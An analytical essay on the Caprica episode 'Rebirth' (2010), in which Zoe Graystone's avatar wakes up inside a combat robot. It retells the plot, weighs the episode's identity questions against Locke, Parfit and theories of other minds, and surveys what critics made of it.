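# Caprica's "Rebirth" (2010): Zoe Graystone's Avatar in a Cylon Body

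## What happens in "Rebirth", and how did Zoe come to be inside a robot?

"Rebirth" is the second episode of *Caprica*, an American science fiction series and prequel to *Battlestar Galactica*. Mark Verheiden wrote it and Jonas Pate directed it. The cable channel Syfy first showed it on 29 January 2010, a week after the pilot's television premiere. *Battlestar Galactica* is about a war between humans and the Cylons, robots that humans built and that later rebelled. *Caprica* takes place 58 years earlier, on the planet of that name, when the first Cylon is still a prototype in a company laboratory. The prototype's mind is a digital double of Zoe Graystone, the manufacturer's dead teenage daughter, and only Zoe's best friend knows it is there.

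Catalogues number the episode differently. Some services split the feature-length pilot in two, so Apple TV's *Rebirth* (2010) listing and Microsoft's *Caprica Pilot, Part 1* page both count "Rebirth" as episode 3. The fan guide BreezeWiki's *Rebirth* calls it the second episode and the third produced hour, which is probably the clearest description. Apple lists the date as 5 February 2010, a week after the broadcast.

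### The double and the stolen chip

Remi Aubuchon and Ronald D. Moore's pilot brings two families together. Daniel Graystone is a computer magnate who invented the holoband, a headset through which Capricans enter a shared virtual world. His wife, Amanda, is a surgeon, and Zoe is their only child. Joseph Adama is a lawyer from the planet Tauron who works for a Tauron crime syndicate and has been calling himself Adams to fit in on Caprica. He and his wife, Shannon, have a daughter, Tamara, and a son, William.

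Most people in this society worship many gods. Zoe, her boyfriend Ben Stark and her best friend Lacy Rand have joined the Soldiers of the One (STO), a secret movement that believes in a single god, and plan to run away together to the planet Gemenon. Lacy loses her nerve at the station. On the train, Zoe notices that Ben is wearing explosives, and he sets them off before she can stop him. Caprica Wiki's *Pilot* gives the death toll as 500. The dead include Zoe, Shannon Adama and Tamara Adama.

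Before she died, the original Zoe, a gifted programmer, gave her avatar, the figure that represented her in the virtual world, the ability to think and feel for itself. According to Caprica Wiki's *Zoe Graystone*, she did this by mining past records of herself. The television critic at Jammer's Reviews describes a scene in which the avatar lists many kinds of everyday data that might serve to recreate a personality, and takes it as a hint of how much of any person is already stored somewhere. The makers' commentary on the pilot, in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Caprica pilot*, also discusses creating avatars from "digital footprints". Barr, in *Caprica*, an online study of the pilot, notes that the pilot's figure for the capacity of the human brain differs between releases, at about 300 megabytes in the DVD version and about 100 terabytes in the version that Syfy broadcast.

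The avatar is based on records, some of them private, and on a live link to the original Zoe. The records alone could pass for a very thorough customer profile, but Zoe also used a biofeedback program that let the avatar feel her body's sensations. When Lacy looks for the avatar in the virtual world after the bombing, she finds it covered in blood because, as Caprica Wiki explains, it had felt Zoe die. Daniel later builds an avatar of Tamara Adama too, but he does so after her death, when no such link is possible. That avatar panics because it cannot feel its own heartbeat.

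Daniel learns of Zoe's avatar when he catches Lacy at Zoe's computer. He persuades Lacy to take him to it, talks over old memories with it, and then takes the program out of the virtual world by force. He wants to give it a body. His company, Graystone Industries, is developing the U-87, a combat robot for the Caprican government, but the project is late and over budget, and the robot performs very badly in tests. It lacks a working meta-cognitive processor (MCP), the chip that would give it intelligence. Daniel's rival Tomas Vergis has one. Daniel knows of Joseph's criminal connections and suggests that Joseph could speak to his dead family again. Joseph asks his brother Sam, an enforcer for the syndicate, to steal the chip. When Joseph meets the avatar that Daniel has made of Tamara, he calls it an abomination.

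Daniel fits the stolen MCP into the U-87 and uploads Zoe's avatar. The robot works for a few minutes, calls him "Daddy" and collapses. He goes back to the virtual world to look for the avatar, finds it gone, and believes he has lost his daughter a second time. The robot recovers well enough to win him the defence contract. When the defence secretary asks what the machine is called, Daniel says it is a Cylon, a "Cybernetic Lifeform Node". In the final scene, the Cylon telephones Lacy. The upload had worked, and the mind now running in the robot is the one fans call Zoe-R.

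### Zoe in the robot

"Rebirth" begins a month after the bombing, with a dream that Slant Magazine's *Caprica Recap* describes as a jumble of the original Zoe's memories, the avatar's memories and the U-87's battle tests. Hameed, Winston and Jenkins also discuss the dream in *Capricology*, a weekly exchange between scholars about the series. Jenkins, who studies media, notes that the images burst out of static, and he finds the three kinds of memory coexisting uneasily in one body for the rest of the episode.

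At Graystone Industries, Daniel's colleague Cyrus Xander reports that the MCP works only in this one U-87, a serious problem because the company has a contract for 100,000 robots. Daniel orders the prototype moved to his home laboratory so he can study it over the weekend.

Before the move, Zoe calls Lacy at school. In Battlestar Wiki's *Rebirth*, an act-by-act retelling of the episode, she complains that she loses track of time and dreams of both her life as an avatar and the original Zoe's life. Lacy offers to tell Sister Clarice Willow, who runs their school. Zoe refuses and makes her promise to tell nobody, because the only control she has left is that no one knows she exists. In BreezeWiki's summary, she also objects that Clarice only wants her original programming. Gizmodo's *Caprica Takes Us Inside The Tragedy Of Robot Consciousness* finds it understandable that she doesn't trust her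 father, who put her on the chip, but wonders why she doesn't turn to her other friends in the STO.

Two technicians, Philomon and Drew, are in charge of the robot. Philomon talks to it gently and calls it "she". Drew finds this ridiculous and considers the machine "just a tool", a phrase quoted in The A.V. Club's *Caprica* review. While Philomon is trying out voice commands, Drew loses patience, straps the robot down hard and jokes that "she likes it rough". Zoe feels it and does nothing. Pate cuts between the robot and the actress Alessandra Torresani, so the audience sees a girl in the straps. The men crate her and load her into a truck, and on the road she starts to break out. She is nearly free by the time they reach the Graystone house. Philomon calms her by talking to her, then removes the MCP, which shuts her off.

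Inside the house, Drew notices a damaged part on the robot's face. Philomon objects that they should run a diagnostic first, but Drew starts working on it with a tool. When the tool reaches her face, Zoe reacts and takes off the tip of one of his fingers. Philomon finds the fingertip on the floor and rushes Drew to hospital. Left alone, Zoe works herself out of the restraints, wipes blood from her cheek, and looks at her hand, which is the metal hand of the U-87.

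Daniel still needs 99,999 more robots, and his staff offer little comfort. Philomon suspects that the MCP is spreading some of its control into the smaller units of this body. When Daniel complains that they have managed only one soldier, Philomon replies that it is "a really good one", a line that Reactor's *Caprica S1, Ep2* (2010) quotes with some affection. Later Amanda comes down to the laboratory to talk about a memorial service for the victims and finds the family dog lying at the robot's feet. Zoe, standing in front of her, hears Amanda joke that she once saw the robot in a movie and call it a "monster".

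Zoe rings Lacy again and asks her to come to the house. Daniel had revoked Lacy's access in the pilot, and several viewers asked how she got in. According to Battlestar Wiki, the show later explained, through a Twitter account it ran for the family's robot servant, Serge, that Zoe had told him to let her in. While she waits, Zoe goes up to her old bedroom and sits on the bed, which collapses under the robot's weight. When Lacy arrives, Zoe asks her, "Do I look male to you?" Lacy says yes, and Zoe swears. Battlestar Wiki's summary of the question has "real" instead of "male", but TV Fanatic and Gizmodo both quote it with "male".

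The avatar then tells Lacy that people order her about, that she has hurt a man who touched her, and that her mother has called her a monster. She says that Zoe's original program is destroyed and that she feels like three beings in one body. Lacy suggests the word "trinity". Lacy has doubts, but she hugs the robot. Composer Bear McCreary reuses the chords he wrote for the pilot scene in which Lacy first found the avatar. That meeting also ended in a hug, and the pilot's director, Jeffrey Reiner, described it in the Battlestar Wiki commentary as "almost like a rebirth of her".

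### The other families, and Amanda's speech

Joseph Adama spends the episode trying to reach the avatar of his daughter, Tamara. He drives to her old school by mistake, imagines her at the dinner table, and leaves messages that Daniel does not return. His son skips class to learn petty crime from his uncle Sam. When Joseph corners Daniel at the memorial, Daniel tells him that Tamara's avatar is gone, which leaves Joseph thinking she may be alone somewhere in the virtual world. Clarice, who is secretly a member of the STO, invites Lacy to lunch. Clarice lives in a group marriage with several husbands and wives. Her youngest husband, Nestor, a computing student, steers the conversation towards Zoe's work and remarks that a great program "can outlive you, like a work of art", but Lacy reveals nothing.

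Amanda's storyline leads to the climax. She has been watching home videos of Zoe when Jordan Duram, the government agent investigating the bombing, asks her about Zoe's boyfriend. She did not know Zoe had one. Lacy then lets slip that Zoe expected to find a "new family" on Gemenon. At the memorial, Ben's mother confirms the relationship and gives Amanda some of Zoe's belongings, including a brooch shaped like an infinity sign, the emblem of the STO. Amanda walks to the microphone and tells the crowd and the television audience that she never knew her daughter and that her daughter was a terrorist. The crowd turns on the Graystones and chases their car. Zoe, in the robot, watches the broadcast. Zoe did belong to the STO, but viewers of the pilot know that Ben carried the bomb and that Zoe tried to stop him.

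Critics disagreed sharply over whether Amanda would make such an announcement. Slant Magazine thought the speech showy and contrived enough to derail the episode, though its reviewer allowed that Paula Malcomson might have underplayed the build-up. "I just don't buy it," wrote the critic at Jammer's Reviews, who expected a billionaire's wife to know what the announcement would do to her family. Bureau 42 added that a grieving mother would more likely protect her daughter's memory. Jenkins, in the exchange with Hameed and colleagues, could not tell what had motivated her. The favourable review in Cultural Learnings' *Caprica* (2010) argued that the outburst stands out because Verheiden keeps melodrama out of the Graystone marriage for most of the hour. Several commenters on the Jammer's Reviews piece also defended it. One said that Amanda felt betrayal, anger and guilt on top of grief and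 had a podium within reach, and another said that logic cannot prove an emotional response wrong.

The defenders are persuasive about Amanda's state of mind, and Verheiden does prepare her belief step by step, through Duram, Lacy and the brooch. Her decision to announce it to a crowd of bereaved families is harder to explain. The writers could have given a reason in the next episode, "Reins of a Waterfall", but according to the recap in the Los Angeles Times' *Caprica* (2010) interview with Moore, the only explanation was that "it just came out". The recap's writer called this "downright self-destructive".

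## Is the mind in the robot Zoe Graystone?

Lacy calls the mind in the robot Zoe, and it thinks of itself as Zoe too. "Rebirth" treats two questions as one: whether the avatar was ever the same person as the girl who made her, and whether the mind now in the U-87 is that avatar. The girl and the avatar were probably two people. There is a much stronger case that the mind in the robot is the avatar, although the trouble with the chip complicates it.

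### The girl and her double

In the pilot, the avatar describes her relation to Zoe in several ways. Weiss (2015), in *Deus in Machina*, quotes her telling Daniel that she is "sort of her" and, a moment later, "I am her. I'm Zoe Graystone." Belton (2019), in *Representations of Posthuman Women in Contemporary Science Fiction Television*, quotes another exchange with Daniel in which the avatar compares the original Zoe to a twin sister, takes that back, and settles on "echoes of one another". The avatar offers her memories as evidence that she is Zoe, telling Lacy that she remembers the real world and growing up with Lacy.

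John Locke made memory central to personal identity in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He held that a person extends back as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought with it the consciousness of the prince's past life, the resulting person would be the prince. Thomas Reid later imagined an old general who remembers his first campaign as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he received as a boy, which the officer still remembered. By Locke's rule, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Philosophers who wanted to keep Locke's idea therefore turned from direct memory to overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, which they call psychological continuity.

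Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the psychological continuity theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls two people at different times strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as hold from one day to the next in almost any actual life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. For the later person to be the earlier one, the chain must also have the right kind of cause and must not branch, meaning that nobody else stands in the same relation to the earlier person.

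The avatar is hard to identify with Zoe because the two existed at the same time. In Caprica Wiki's account of the pilot, they talk face to face in a private room of the virtual world on the day before the bombing. The avatar apologises for failing to go through with a plan and asks Zoe not to make her go back out onto the nightclub floor, and Zoe agrees. The next day, Zoe dies on a train and the avatar survives. A single person cannot be both dead and alive. Zoe's death left the avatar as the only remaining candidate for being Zoe, but it could hardly make her someone she had not been that morning. David Lewis proposed in 1976 that when a life splits, two people were there all along and shared everything up to the split. On that view, the avatar might speak truly about growing up with Lacy, but she and the girl on the train would still be two people.

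Parfit accepted that a copy in this position is not the original, but he didn't think this matters much. In one of his examples, a scanner on Earth records a man's whole body and a machine on Mars builds a replica. The man survives the scan, but it damages his heart and he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his replica over an intercom. Parfit thought the man should regard dying and leaving this replica behind as about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has his memories and character and will carry on his life. The original Zoe's situation is quite similar, except that she did not know she was about to die.

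How much comfort she could have taken from it depends on how alike the avatar and the original Zoe still were. In a later episode, "Things We Lock Away", the avatar believes that the original Zoe caused the bombing. Gizmodo's *On Caprica, there are too many Zoes and not enough Adamas* finds the mistake natural, because the avatar comes from an earlier Zoe and had been developing on her own in the virtual world for some time. It concludes that she "really is a different person from her maker". The avatar had felt Zoe's death through the live link between them, but apparently had not learned what Zoe knew or intended on the train.

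The same episode connects identity to guilt. Tamara's avatar holds Zoe's avatar responsible for the bombing, and Zoe's avatar accepts the punishment until a vision of another Zoe asks whether she means to pay for the dead girl's sins or, in the words Belton quotes, "own yourself". Locke would have agreed with the vision. He called "person" a forensic term, a word for assigning actions and blame, and he did not think anyone should answer for an act they could not be conscious of having done. Lacy makes a similar distinction in "The Imperfections of Memory". According to the Los Angeles Times recap, she tells the avatar that it was "Original Zoe" who wanted her on that train.

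Ben Scarlato, in *Caprica: Artificial Heavens* (2010), mentions the possibility of several copies and the lack of continuity as reasons to deny that either girl's avatar is the original. He then argues that grieving people will not care whether it is, because they want the chance to say goodbye and to have the person back in their lives. This seems right about Daniel, who by that point in the series admits that he is offering copies. But Parfit was asking what the dying person has reason to hope for, and she might not get that from a copy even if it satisfied every mourner.

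Nestor also tells Lacy over lunch that pieces of old programs survive for decades inside newer technology, and he compares a great program to a work of art that outlives its author. The reviewer at The A.V. Club calls this the key line of the episode and takes it to refer to the avatar. The comparison fits the view that there were two Zoes. Nobody thinks a painter survives as her painting, so if the comparison is a good one, the avatar is something Zoe left behind, and Zoe is dead. Unlike a painting, though, the avatar can call Zoe's best friend and ask for help.

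### A mind rebuilt from records

Unlike Parfit's replica, the avatar does not come from an exact record of a person's body, which weakens the comparison. Brad Templeton, in *Caprica, uploading and gods* (2010), thought *Caprica* was the first television series with uploading as its central theme. He defines uploading as the transfer of a human mind into computerised form, and he counts the avatars of Zoe and Tamara as uploaded beings. By a strict reading of his definition, the original Zoe never uploaded herself, because she worked from records and did not transfer her mind. The avatar tells Daniel, in a speech that Weiss transcribes, "You can't download a personality. There's no way to translate the data."

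Scanning a brain is a different procedure from rebuilding a mind from records. Belton takes her account of scanning from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who divides it into mapping, simulation and embodiment. To copy a mouse's mind, researchers would dissect the brain, image every piece, assemble the images into a blueprint, run the result on a computer and give it a body. If this worked, it would capture things the mouse had never shown in its behaviour. Someone working from records has to infer a mind from what the person did, and many different minds could have left the same shopping receipts. The avatar's list of sources does include "synaptic records", which sound like data about the brain itself, so the makers of the pilot may have intended a combination of the two methods.

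A commenter on Templeton's post, who signs as alan, argued that data gathered from many sources over several years would not contain enough information to make an avatar of Zoe, and that recorded facts about a person do not amount to consciousness. The objection about consciousness would mean that the avatar has no mind, which is hard to reconcile with how the series presents her. The objection about missing information is a bigger problem for her claim to be Zoe, because she could have a real mind and still be someone else. The critic at Jammer's Reviews agrees that raw data cannot make a person and treats the step from data to person as the miracle in Zoe's invention, noting that the dialogue even raises the possibility of a divine miracle.

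Amanda watches her home videos without learning that Zoe had a boyfriend, which shows how little records can settle. In the exchange with Hameed and colleagues, Jenkins observes that Amanda views the recordings through her own idea of who Zoe was, until a photograph from Ben's mother makes her see Zoe differently. A program built from Amanda's tapes might well have reproduced Amanda's idea of Zoe. The original Zoe had far better material to work with, including her knowledge of herself, but that does not entirely remove the difficulty.

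The problem with rebuilding a mind from records is most serious for memory. One of Amanda's videos shows Zoe as a small child at a water park. Suppose the avatar remembers that day. A brain scan would have copied any trace the day left in Zoe's brain. A mind rebuilt from records might have only the video to go on, so its memory of the day from Zoe's point of view would have to be constructed from a parent's recording. Parfit, following Sydney Shoemaker, used "quasi-memory" for an apparent memory of an experience that someone really had, provided that the experience caused the memory in the right way. If the avatar's memory came from the video, the event caused it, but Zoe's experience of the event may have played no part.

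Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological view, which require the normal cause (a continuing brain), any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He thought that any cause would do for what matters in survival, so on his view the avatar could have all of it if the reconstruction was accurate. But nobody can fully check its accuracy, because Zoe, the only person who could have confirmed her most private memories, is dead.

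Jenkins discusses Kathryn Bigelow's film *Strange Days*, in which people record how an experience felt as well as how it looked. The closest equivalent in *Caprica* is the biofeedback program Zoe used while she was alive. Jenkins focuses mainly on how such recordings affect the living. The film's hero keeps replaying a lost love affair, and a friend warns him that mourning requires forgetting. Jenkins thinks Amanda does much the same with her videos, while Daniel would like to forget. He also wonders whether Sam Adama's tattoos, which tell other Taurons what he has done, are comparable to the memories on Zoe's chip. The comparison probably favours the sceptics, because the tattoos are only a record of deeds that Sam himself remembers.

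Daniel tries to settle the question with the principle that "a difference that makes no difference is no difference." Weiss considers this circular and thinks grief leads him to accept it. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Paul Ricœur between sameness, which lets an observer recognize a thing again by its features, and selfhood, which belongs to someone who can speak of a body as their own. Daniel checks the avatar for sameness, finds that she shares his memories of Zoe, and concludes that he has found Zoe's self. Weiss thinks the series leaves open whether he is right. The scene in which Zoe and her avatar talk to each other is a stronger reason to doubt him than any flaw in the avatar's memories, since even a perfect copy would have been a second person in that room.

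### From the virtual world to the robot

The avatar and the mind in the robot never had a scene of that kind. The avatar vanished from the virtual world at the upload, and her original program is gone. The mind in the robot remembers the virtual world and still trusts Lacy, so it is psychologically continuous with the avatar, and the avatar has no other successor.

Viewers who accept that the avatar survived her capture in the pilot have little reason to say that she died in the upload. Hameed describes the mind in the robot as an image of an avatar, and one could argue that the upload made a copy and destroyed the original. Moving a program between machines usually does mean copying it and erasing the old version, but the avatar had already gone through something similar when Daniel captured her program and later talked to her in a virtual room again.

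The chip is harder to explain. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Meta-cognitive processor*, it never worked for Vergis's own scientists. When Daniel's staff install it in any U-87 except the prototype, they get what Battlestar Wiki's synopsis calls "morons".

Malcolm MacIver, the series' technical script consultant, discussed the problem in an interview with ScriptPhD. Viewers know the "real reason", that only one robot had Zoe in it, but the engineers don't. They needed a theory of their own, and the one described in the interview is based on biology. An animal can walk with very little of its brain because the spinal cord controls most of the movement, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks popularised a way of building robots on the same principle. Philomon therefore theorises that control has spread from the chip into the body.

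The real explanation does not quite work without Philomon's. Zoe runs on the chip and shuts off without it, so putting the chip into another U-87 ought to put her there too. If it doesn't, perhaps some of what she needs remains in the first body, which is more or less what Philomon thinks.

Five episodes later, "The Imperfections of Memory" offers a different kind of explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times recap, the chip worked only because of Zoe's unusual method of creating a duplicate of herself. Zoe also goes on a virtual date with Philomon and may unintentionally give him the key to building more Cylons. The new idea is a "generative" system, which the recap interprets as something like instinctive evolution that a programmer could start. This explanation accounts for Vergis's failure, since he had the chip but no avatar to run on it, but it doesn't explain why Zoe's own chip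 failed in a second body.

Belton uses the one-body chip to argue against "patternism", a term she takes from Joshua Raulerson for the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that a person is a pattern of information that any machine could run. She argues that *Caprica* raises this idea to refute it. The avatar looks like a pure pattern while she is in the virtual world, but once she is in the robot she is "inextricably linked to her new body". Belton also cites the biofeedback program and the panic Tamara's avatar feels at having no heartbeat. Her reading draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's claim that information always exists in some physical medium, and that the medium affects it. Hameed reaches a similar conclusion more casually, saying that the robot has its own personal identity because its software works with only one body.

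One problem with this argument is that a mind can depend on a piece of hardware without being partly made of it. A patient on a ventilator needs it for every thought she has, but nobody concludes that the ventilator is part of who she is. Another problem is that a patternist could accept everything Philomon says. If Zoe's pattern has spread from the chip into the body, then the engineers moved only some of it and should copy the rest. The case against patternism would be strong if a complete copy had failed in an identical machine, but nobody in the episode tries that.

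Later events also count against Belton's reading. Belton herself notes that Zoe escapes from the robot in the ninth episode, and Weiss describes her return to the virtual world after the robot's destruction. Zoe's mind ran in the virtual world both before and after it ran in the U-87, so it cannot be inseparable from the robot.

Belton's broader claim, that bodies matter to who people are, is better supported. Jenkins points out that Zoe sees herself as if she still had her old body. Weiss notices that the camera shows either the girl or the machine and never lays one image over the other, which she reads as a sign that Zoe cannot accept a body her father has forced on her. Belton reports that by the end of the series Zoe is working with her parents on a more human body. This suggests that a girl's body is part of Zoe's idea of herself, and that the U-87 is a place where she is stuck. Achouche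 (2017), in *Caprica, l'utopisme technologique et le « cyborg spirituel »*, finds a mechanistic and dualistic view of body and mind in the series, nearly the opposite of Belton's reading. Achouche's interpretation is understandable, because Zoe's mind changes hosts so often.

### Lacy's "trinity"

Zoe complains that she feels like three beings in one body: the girl, the avatar and the robot. Lacy tries to comfort her by explaining "trinity" as "three faces of one thing", but that changes Zoe's description from three beings to one.

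The Christian doctrine of the Trinity, which church councils worked out in the fourth century, holds that there is one God in three persons, the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Each is fully God, and none is either of the others. Lacy's phrase "three faces of one thing" is closer to modalism, the teaching that Father, Son and Spirit are three ways in which a single divine person appears, which the church rejected as a heresy. Battlestar Wiki also mentions the Trimurti, the Hindu grouping of three gods. Lacy's phrase doesn't fit Zoe well, because the girl and the avatar used to talk to each other, and faces of one thing don't do that, at least if that thing is a single person.

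It is also unclear whether the robot contributes a third mind or only a body. Hameed expected the U-87, as a machine designed to kill, to have its own personality that would clash with Zoe's. The episode's opening dream might support him if the scenes of shooting are the U-87's own memories, as Slant Magazine's reviewer, Tony Dayoub, takes them to be. But the reviewer at Cultural Learnings places the shooting after Zoe's personality went into the machine. If that is right, the memories are Zoe's, from her first days in a new body, and the dream would be evidence of a single mind.

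People who worked on the series also disagreed about how many Zoes there were. Alessandra Torresani told the Los Angeles Times' *'Caprica' countdown* (2010) that she was playing "five different people", all based on the same idea. In *Interview with Caprica's science advisor Malcolm MacIver* (2010), MacIver described one Zoe with several "kinds of being": in a robot, in virtual reality, and "really real". His view is closer to Lacy's.

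Critics mostly objected to the word itself. Gizmodo's reviewer, who loved the hug in the same scene, called the line "incredibly glib and wrong" and wished the writers would stop forcing Christian references into the show. Hameed found the writing heavy-handed and thought Zoe's confusion should have been allowed to develop before it was given a label. Winston agreed that it was heavy-handed and proposed a "trifecta" of questions instead: who Zoe is, what she is, and who or what she was. Dayoub was more sympathetic, pointing out that Lacy is still exploring monotheism and would naturally describe her friend's situation in religious terms.

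That is a fair defence of Lacy, though not of the label. The Cultural Learnings reviewer accepted the label, calling Zoe "Robot, Daughter and the Virtual Spirit", but he also wrote that Zoe Graystone "is no more", which means one of the three is a dead girl. He also noticed, more tellingly, that the mind in the robot calls herself Zoe but refers to "Zoe's memories" as if they had belonged to someone else.

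## What could show the others that she is a person?

The people in the laboratory can't directly observe whether the U-87 has a mind, just as they can't with another human being. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. People know their own pain by having it, but must infer other people's from what they do and say. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of this inference in 1865. He argued that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave in the ways his own feelings cause him to behave.

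Mill's argument generalises from a single case, which is weak evidence about everybody else. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that we credit others with minds because that best explains their behaviour. Neither argument gives the others much reason to credit Zoe with a mind, because her body is nothing like Drew's or Philomon's, and the two engineers can always find another explanation for what a prototype does. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that people usually skip the argument and adopt a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, but nobody at Graystone Industries applies this convention to the U-87.

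### Locke's definition

Being a person takes more than having feelings. Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He left the body out on purpose, because he thought the word "man" refers partly to shape and "person" does not. Just before the definition, he retells a traveller's story about a parrot in Brazil that gave sensible answers to a prince's questions. He says people who heard such a bird reason would still call it a parrot, and would still call a creature of human shape a man even if it had no more sense than a parrot.

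Zoe meets most of Locke's definition of a person in "Rebirth". She gets out of a crate and arranges for Lacy to enter a guarded house, which takes intelligence. She turns down Lacy's offer to tell Clarice and gives a reason. She reflects on her own state when she complains of losing track of time. She meets the last condition least clearly, because she says she feels like three beings, and Locke's person considers itself one. But to complain about losing hours, she has to think of herself as having existed through them.

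Almost all of this evidence comes from her conversations with Lacy or from moments when she is alone. The people who handle the robot see very little of it.

### What each of them sees

Drew admires the machine. In Battlestar Wiki's transcription of the dialogue, he calls it a "great piece of engineering", and he objects only when Philomon replies that "she" gives him the chills. "It's not a person. It's useful," Drew says. He seems to treat its usefulness as evidence that it isn't a person, although he is a person and is useful to Graystone Industries himself. Later, when he straps the robot down, he uses the pronoun as a joke, which depends on there being nobody inside to like or dislike anything.

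Philomon comes closer to recognizing Zoe as a person, and he has better evidence than Drew. Teresa Jusino, reviewing the episode for Reactor, thinks he sees an intelligent being whenever he looks at the robot, although he has no idea that Zoe is in it. The robot does things he thought no robot could do, and in the truck it calmed down when he talked to it, as a frightened person or animal might. But then he pulls out its chip, and he explains why it works so well by how control spreads through the hardware. He calls the robot "she", but perhaps only as sailors do a ship. Much later he learns that Zoe is in the robot. His fondness for the machine has not prepared him for this, and she ends up killing him. Torresani, in Gizmodo's *Caprica's stars talk gay gangsters, robot love stories and New Cap City*, calls him the only person who understood her character and says that he "just turned on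 me".

Critics differ on how far to blame Daniel. Levinson (2010) says he had no way of knowing whose mind was on the chip. Jenkins, in the exchange with Hameed and colleagues, thinks he doesn't care enough to look, after trying so hard in the pilot to keep his daughter's memories alive. Neither is quite right. Daniel had more to go on than anyone, because he put the avatar into this robot and heard it call him "Daddy". He is also still looking for her. Battlestar Wiki's synopsis has him in his office trying to solve the problem of the U-87 and, in the same scene, to work out where the avatar went. Slant Magazine suggests that he fails to recognise the cause of the robot's behaviour "on a conscious level at least". When Amanda asks whom he is angry with, his list includes "her" and "the robot", one after the other, and she answers that the robot didn't do anything.

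That is kinder than what she says to it directly. She calls it a "monster" as a joke about its shape, and she doesn't try to find out more.

The Graystones also have a talking robot servant, Serge. While Daniel throws balls of paper around his office, Serge plays recorded cheers and tells him that the crowd demands another hour of play. Daniel jokes to Amanda that Serge has a crush on the U-87 and wants time alone with it. Nobody in the house seems to think that Serge feels anything, although he can hold a conversation. If Zoe spoke, her parents would need some reason to take her words more seriously than his.

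Caesar, the family dog, is the only one to treat the robot as company. Winston calls this a "come-to-Lassie moment", after the heroic collie of film and television, and says that animals don't lie, "at least not on television". The writers return to the idea at the end of the seventh episode, "The Imperfections of Memory", when the dog's behaviour in the laboratory prompts Daniel to look into the robot's red eye and say his daughter's name. Levinson finds the recognition clear but can't see how it works, since the robot doesn't look, move or smell like Zoe. Caesar also knew only the original Zoe and had never met the avatar, which had no body until Daniel gave it one. If the dog recognises anything, it must be something the avatar inherited, perhaps a way of moving. A dog lying at a machine's feet is weak evidence within the story, but it is a clear signal from the writers to the audience.

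Zoe phones Lacy and tells her that she is in the robot, so Lacy doesn't have to infer it from the robot's behaviour. Belton notes that Lacy had been sceptical about the avatar in the pilot until she embraced it, and that the blood covering the avatar then disappeared. Lacy accepts the robot on the word of someone she already believes in, which is how people mostly learn about each other's feelings.

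### The fingertip

The technicians get one dramatic piece of evidence when the robot takes off the end of Drew's finger. The audience has watched Drew hurt Zoe and sees her defend herself, but a safety inspector would call it an accident, because Drew put a tool into a live machine with a damaged part after his colleague had told him to run a diagnostic first.

Pain and a mechanical fault could each make the robot jerk when the tool touches it, so the timing fits both accounts. Even in people, a spinal reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove before the brain has registered the pain. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for example if the robot lashed out at Drew and never at Philomon, but the two men have had only a few hours with it, and they leave for the hospital at once. Then Zoe wipes the blood off her cheek. This does nothing for the machine and makes sense only for someone who minds having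 blood on her face, so it would have been better evidence than the injury if anyone had been there to see it.

### Why she stays hidden

Zoe could end the uncertainty by speaking to her father, and some viewers thought badly of her for staying silent. A commenter at Reactor called it "pretty cold" to let her parents grieve when they might have learned that some form of their daughter still existed. Torresani attributed Zoe's silence partly to stubbornness. In an interview with Matt Mitovich, excerpted in *Interviews* (2010), she said that Zoe and Daniel are "the same person", so the more he tries, the less she will give in.

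Zoe has a better reason for secrecy. In "Rebirth" she tells Lacy that it is the only control she has. According to Slant Magazine's recap of the eighth episode, she later explains that Daniel lied about putting her in the robot, did it to save his military contract, and would use her again if he found her. She also believes that he doesn't really think of her as his daughter. Amanda unknowingly confirms this in the same episode when she tells Clarice that Daniel lost the avatar and never thought it was really Zoe.

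Any proof that she is a person would therefore reach Daniel Graystone first. He owns the robot she inhabits and has 99,999 more to deliver. He might treat her as a daughter, or as the explanation he has been looking for of why this robot works and the others don't. While she stays silent, the others go on treating her as equipment, and she has to put up with straps and crates because protesting would give her away.

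### "Do I look male to you?"

Zoe asks Lacy about how she looks from the outside. In Battlestar Wiki's account she asks whether she looks "real", but the word is probably a mistake for "male", because Zoe swears when Lacy says yes, which would be an odd response to hearing that she looked real.

Gizmodo's reviewer reads the scene as a story about a teenage girl's body image. Zoe feels awkward in her body, and her parents and other people judge it constantly, which the reviewer thinks is not so different from what many girls go through. The reviewer also uses the term "body dysmorphia", which fits less well because it normally describes distress over a flaw that other people hardly notice or can't see. Everyone who meets Zoe can see that her body is an enormous weapon.

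The men in the laboratory have been arguing about her gender as well. Drew says "it" and finds Philomon's "she" unnatural, while Amanda compares the robot to a "guy" in a movie. Drew sees giving the machine a gender as the first step towards treating it as a person, and he wants to avoid that step. Philomon happens to be right to call the robot "she", although nothing about the U-87's shape suggests a girl. They might have learned more from Zoe's question than from the pronouns. A machine that worries about whether it looks male has some idea of itself and knows that others may see it differently, which is much of what Locke required of a person.

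Zoe's picture of herself changes over the season. Winston liked the way "Rebirth" turned the robot into a girl and back, but said she would "vote for a new dress". Zoe has one by the eighth episode, and Flick Filosopher's *'Caprica' blogging* describes it as metallic, almost robotic, and entirely the product of Zoe's imagination.

### The girl and the machine on screen

The audience can see the dress because the directors cut between a computer-generated robot and Torresani standing in its place. Everyone else in the room stays in the same position, so the viewer understands that the two are one character. Torresani told Grbic (2010), in *Comic-Con 2010*, that she had expected the producers to use the robot's body and only her voice. On set, the other actors played to a green stick seven feet tall. Gary Hutzel, the visual effects supervisor, says in AWN's *'Caprica': Where No 'Battlestar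 Galactica' Has Gone Before* that three roving cameras shot the scenes spontaneously, that he worked out the effects on the day of the shoot, and that a small in-house team produced them.

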